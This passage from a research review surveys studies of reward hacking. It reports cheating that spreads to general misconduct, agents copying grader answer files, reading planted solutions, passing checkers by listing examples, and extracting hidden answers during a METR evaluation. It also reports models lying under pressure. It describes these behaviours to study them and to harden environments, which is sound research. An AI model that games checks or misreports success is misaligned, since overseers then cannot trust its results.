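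Partway through training, Yudelson and colleagues tested the opposite framing by adding a prompt that strongly condemned hacking. The model briefly obeyed and its reward dipped, then it went back to cheating and the reward rose again. Its scores on the misconduct evaluations barely changed, which suggests that rewarded disobedience is not enough to cause general misconduct.

### Why the studies disagree

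The documents and hints are one possible cause. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised misconduct in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning, although MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such effect. Documents that discuss many hacks under one name might also lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait. Training would then strengthen that trait and whatever the model associates with it. Yudelson and colleagues used no documents and saw no general misconduct, which fits this explanation. But documents are not necessary, since the Anthropic models also became misaligned when only the prompt described the loopholes.

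Yudelson and colleagues consider other explanations. Their tasks required many different tricks, which may have taught separate skills. A few tricks that always work could instead encourage a more general habit. Their training may also have been too short or poorly tuned. The models themselves are a less likely explanation, because both became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code.

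Ordinary training can also change a model's behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues measured how often their models lied under pressure. For the version with assigned rules, the rate rose from 18.6% to 29.4% after training on loopholes, but it also rose to 25.2% after training on bug fixing with protected tests. Cheating therefore doesn't explain the whole increase after loophole training. Seriously misaligned answers to general questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training.

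Selective publication may make the spread of exploitation look more common than it is. A commenter on the post by Yudelson and colleagues claims that several earlier attempts to cause general misconduct by rewarding hacks failed and were never published.

The evidence that cheating spreads to other coding tasks with loopholes is much stronger than the evidence that it spreads to general misconduct, which depends much more on the model, the prompt and the earlier training. Cheating spread to other coding tasks in several model families. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, it still spread under a prompt against cheating, and the effect remained in a comparison with ordinary coding practice.

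These experiments used a far higher share of faulty tasks than a typical training set contains. Every problem in *Countdown-Code* had a loophole, as did every coding task in the main experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, and between 50% and 100% of the prompts in the 2024 study rewarded the unwanted answer. If only a few per cent of tasks had loopholes, a policy would earn most of its reward from honest work, often on tasks much like the faulty ones. That might keep cheating from spreading, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

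## Exploitation by current agents as tasks get harder

A proxy can fail on only some tasks even if nobody has planted a loophole. With the same checker, wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers on tasks where the policy seldom succeeds. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong on tasks that the policy gets right 60% of the time, compared with about 66% on tasks that it gets right 5% of the time.

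Checks also tend to be weaker on hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, includes longer and more open-ended tasks than before. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs themselves and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An automatic checker for this task would have to score something easier to measure than usefulness.

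A policy that can't solve a problem also loses little by cheating. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that guessing and checking always beats giving up when only the final answer earns reward. It conjectures that this is why models learn to cheat on science problems. GRPO adds to the incentive because it gives a large advantage to a lone success in a group.

Most studies of current agents test models after training, when they no longer learn from reward. The results show on which tasks models exploit a check, but not how training produced this behaviour.

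### Longer chains of work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of job, such as searching server logs and speeding up a program. Each job has six steps. In one, the agent must extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls.

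Thaman also wrote harder versions of the steps, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory. The table shows how often seven of the models used an exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Expected on hard tasks from extra tool calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
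| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes too complex, but longer tasks may simply give them more chances to exploit. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. The last column shows what to expect if each call had the same chance of an exploit on standard and hard tasks. For the models that exploited most, the extra calls could account for the whole increase. The models that rarely exploited did so more often than this predicts, but Thaman warns that the increases for individual models with rates near zero are not statistically reliable. The hard versions also contained more decoy files, which may have given models extra shortcuts.

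In another test, Thaman chained the steps together so that each needed the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and moderately more common in chains of up to four. The rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off. The extra chances to exploit in a longer chain don't explain this pattern, because if every step carried the same small risk, the rate would grow by about a quarter from four steps to five and keep growing after that. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one graded on criteria hidden from the agent, which means the agent cannot check its own work.

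The size of the jump is uncertain because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five of the 65 chains.

The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly by fine-tuning on examples. R1-Zero's much higher rate of exploitation is some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning encouraged it, although other parts of their training also differed.

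Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and moving grading outside the agent's reach with strict format checks. Together, these changes reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, though no single change brought it below 3.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same, so the drop reflects fewer opportunities to exploit the environment, not less willingness to do so.

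### Games with the answer in a nearby file

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied difficulty without always making the task longer. They gave five models text games and access to a simulated file system that contained the solution and the game's source code. The code had an exploitable bug, and a program recorded each time an agent read the solution or used the bug.

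The researchers made the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, a sliding-tile puzzle harder by shuffling it more, and Wordle, a word-guessing game, harder by cutting the guesses from six to two. The hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. The harder Wordle games allowed fewer turns, which is evidence against the idea that models cheat more only because they play for longer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because file operations didn't count as turns, so an agent with two guesses could still search for any length of time. Each model also played only ten games at each level.

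Making the exploit harder to find had the opposite effect. Models read the Wordle solution less often the deeper the researchers hid it among other files. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read it when the prompt gave its location and never read it when they had to find it themselves.

An explicit ban reduced hacking in all five models but didn't eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even hacked less under pressure.

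Extra chances did matter when agents remembered earlier games. In runs of ten Wordle games, three models often took several games to find the solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. This may not show a growing tendency to cheat, because knowing where the file is makes the next hack much easier.

Some of the recorded hacks may also have been innocent. The prompt allowed agents to use the file system and didn't forbid them to open the solution, so an agent might have opened it out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found reasoning in which models described their actions as cheating.

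### Listing examples instead of finding the rule

In some tasks, an agent can exploit the check without searching any files. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains. The model must find a short rule that explains the trains' directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker applies the rule to the same trains, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound ones.

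To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The table gives results for the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed only the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
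| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |

GPT-5 nano exploited the checker on 184 of these puzzles but on none of the 250 easiest, where it found a real rule 99% of the time. Failure alone doesn't explain the exploitation, because GPT-5 mini at low effort failed most of the hard puzzles without ever using the shortcut. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini found more real rules and also used the shortcut more often.

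Each model gave only one answer per puzzle, so it did not get more attempts at harder puzzles. Longer reasoning may still have given it more time to notice the shortcut.

To test the effect of training directly, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renamed trains. With the ordinary checker, the proxy reward began to diverge from the true reward around step 250, and the gap eventually reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renamed trains, there was almost no gap, so the flawed checker caused the exploitation in this experiment. However, two finished Olmo models that had also trained on verifiable rewards did not use the shortcut on any of the puzzles.

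### Tasks with no honest solution

The altered coding problems that Khursheed and colleagues used are the extreme case of difficulty. Honest work cannot pass them, so any pass counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduced these problems in two versions. One changes a single expected result, and the other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

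GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one changed result. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Rates were much lower on short programming puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of tasks with one changed result. These scores date from October 2025, and the developers have since released newer models.

Allowing agents up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks only from 33% to 38%. Changing the instructions or offering an alternative to cheating sometimes had a much larger effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the bug-fixing tasks, letting agents hand a flawed task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Opus 4.1's rate much less.

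However, an agent's behaviour on an obviously impossible task is hard to interpret. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that the agent may decide the tests are broken and repair them openly. Their tasks look achievable and make clear that the agent should do the work itself. Most also contain a clue that leads to a forbidden answer. An agent cheats if it follows the clue to the answer, but not if it only notices the clue. The benchmark covers ten kinds of task, and the table shows five of the nine agents tested.

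| Agent | Average over ten categories | Mathematical research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

The mathematical tasks ask for proofs of open conjectures, so an agent has little hope of succeeding honestly. Every agent opened the planted proof in at least 52% of attempts. Even Claude Opus 5.5 opened it in 62% of attempts, although it cheated no more than 20% of the time in any other category. This fits the idea that difficulty encourages cheating, but the categories also differ in the kind of work and clue they involve. Phan and colleagues list task difficulty among the factors still to investigate.

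These rates are not comparable with Thaman's, because most of the tasks contain a deliberate lead to the answer and failed attempts to cheat also count. Small changes in wording also affect how often agents cheat. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed one sentence in an existing chess test to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs.

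### How cheating changes a measured time horizon

Cheating on long tasks can make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

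| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the way cheating is counted can change it a lot.

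Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated on every attempt at those. METR considers none of its three estimates reliable. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

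Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Researchers could use this range to test whether agents cheat more on long tasks mainly because they have extra chances to or because the tasks are harder. Cheating should become more common between 2 and 30 minutes if extra chances are the main cause, but stay roughly level there and rise only on longer tasks if difficulty is.
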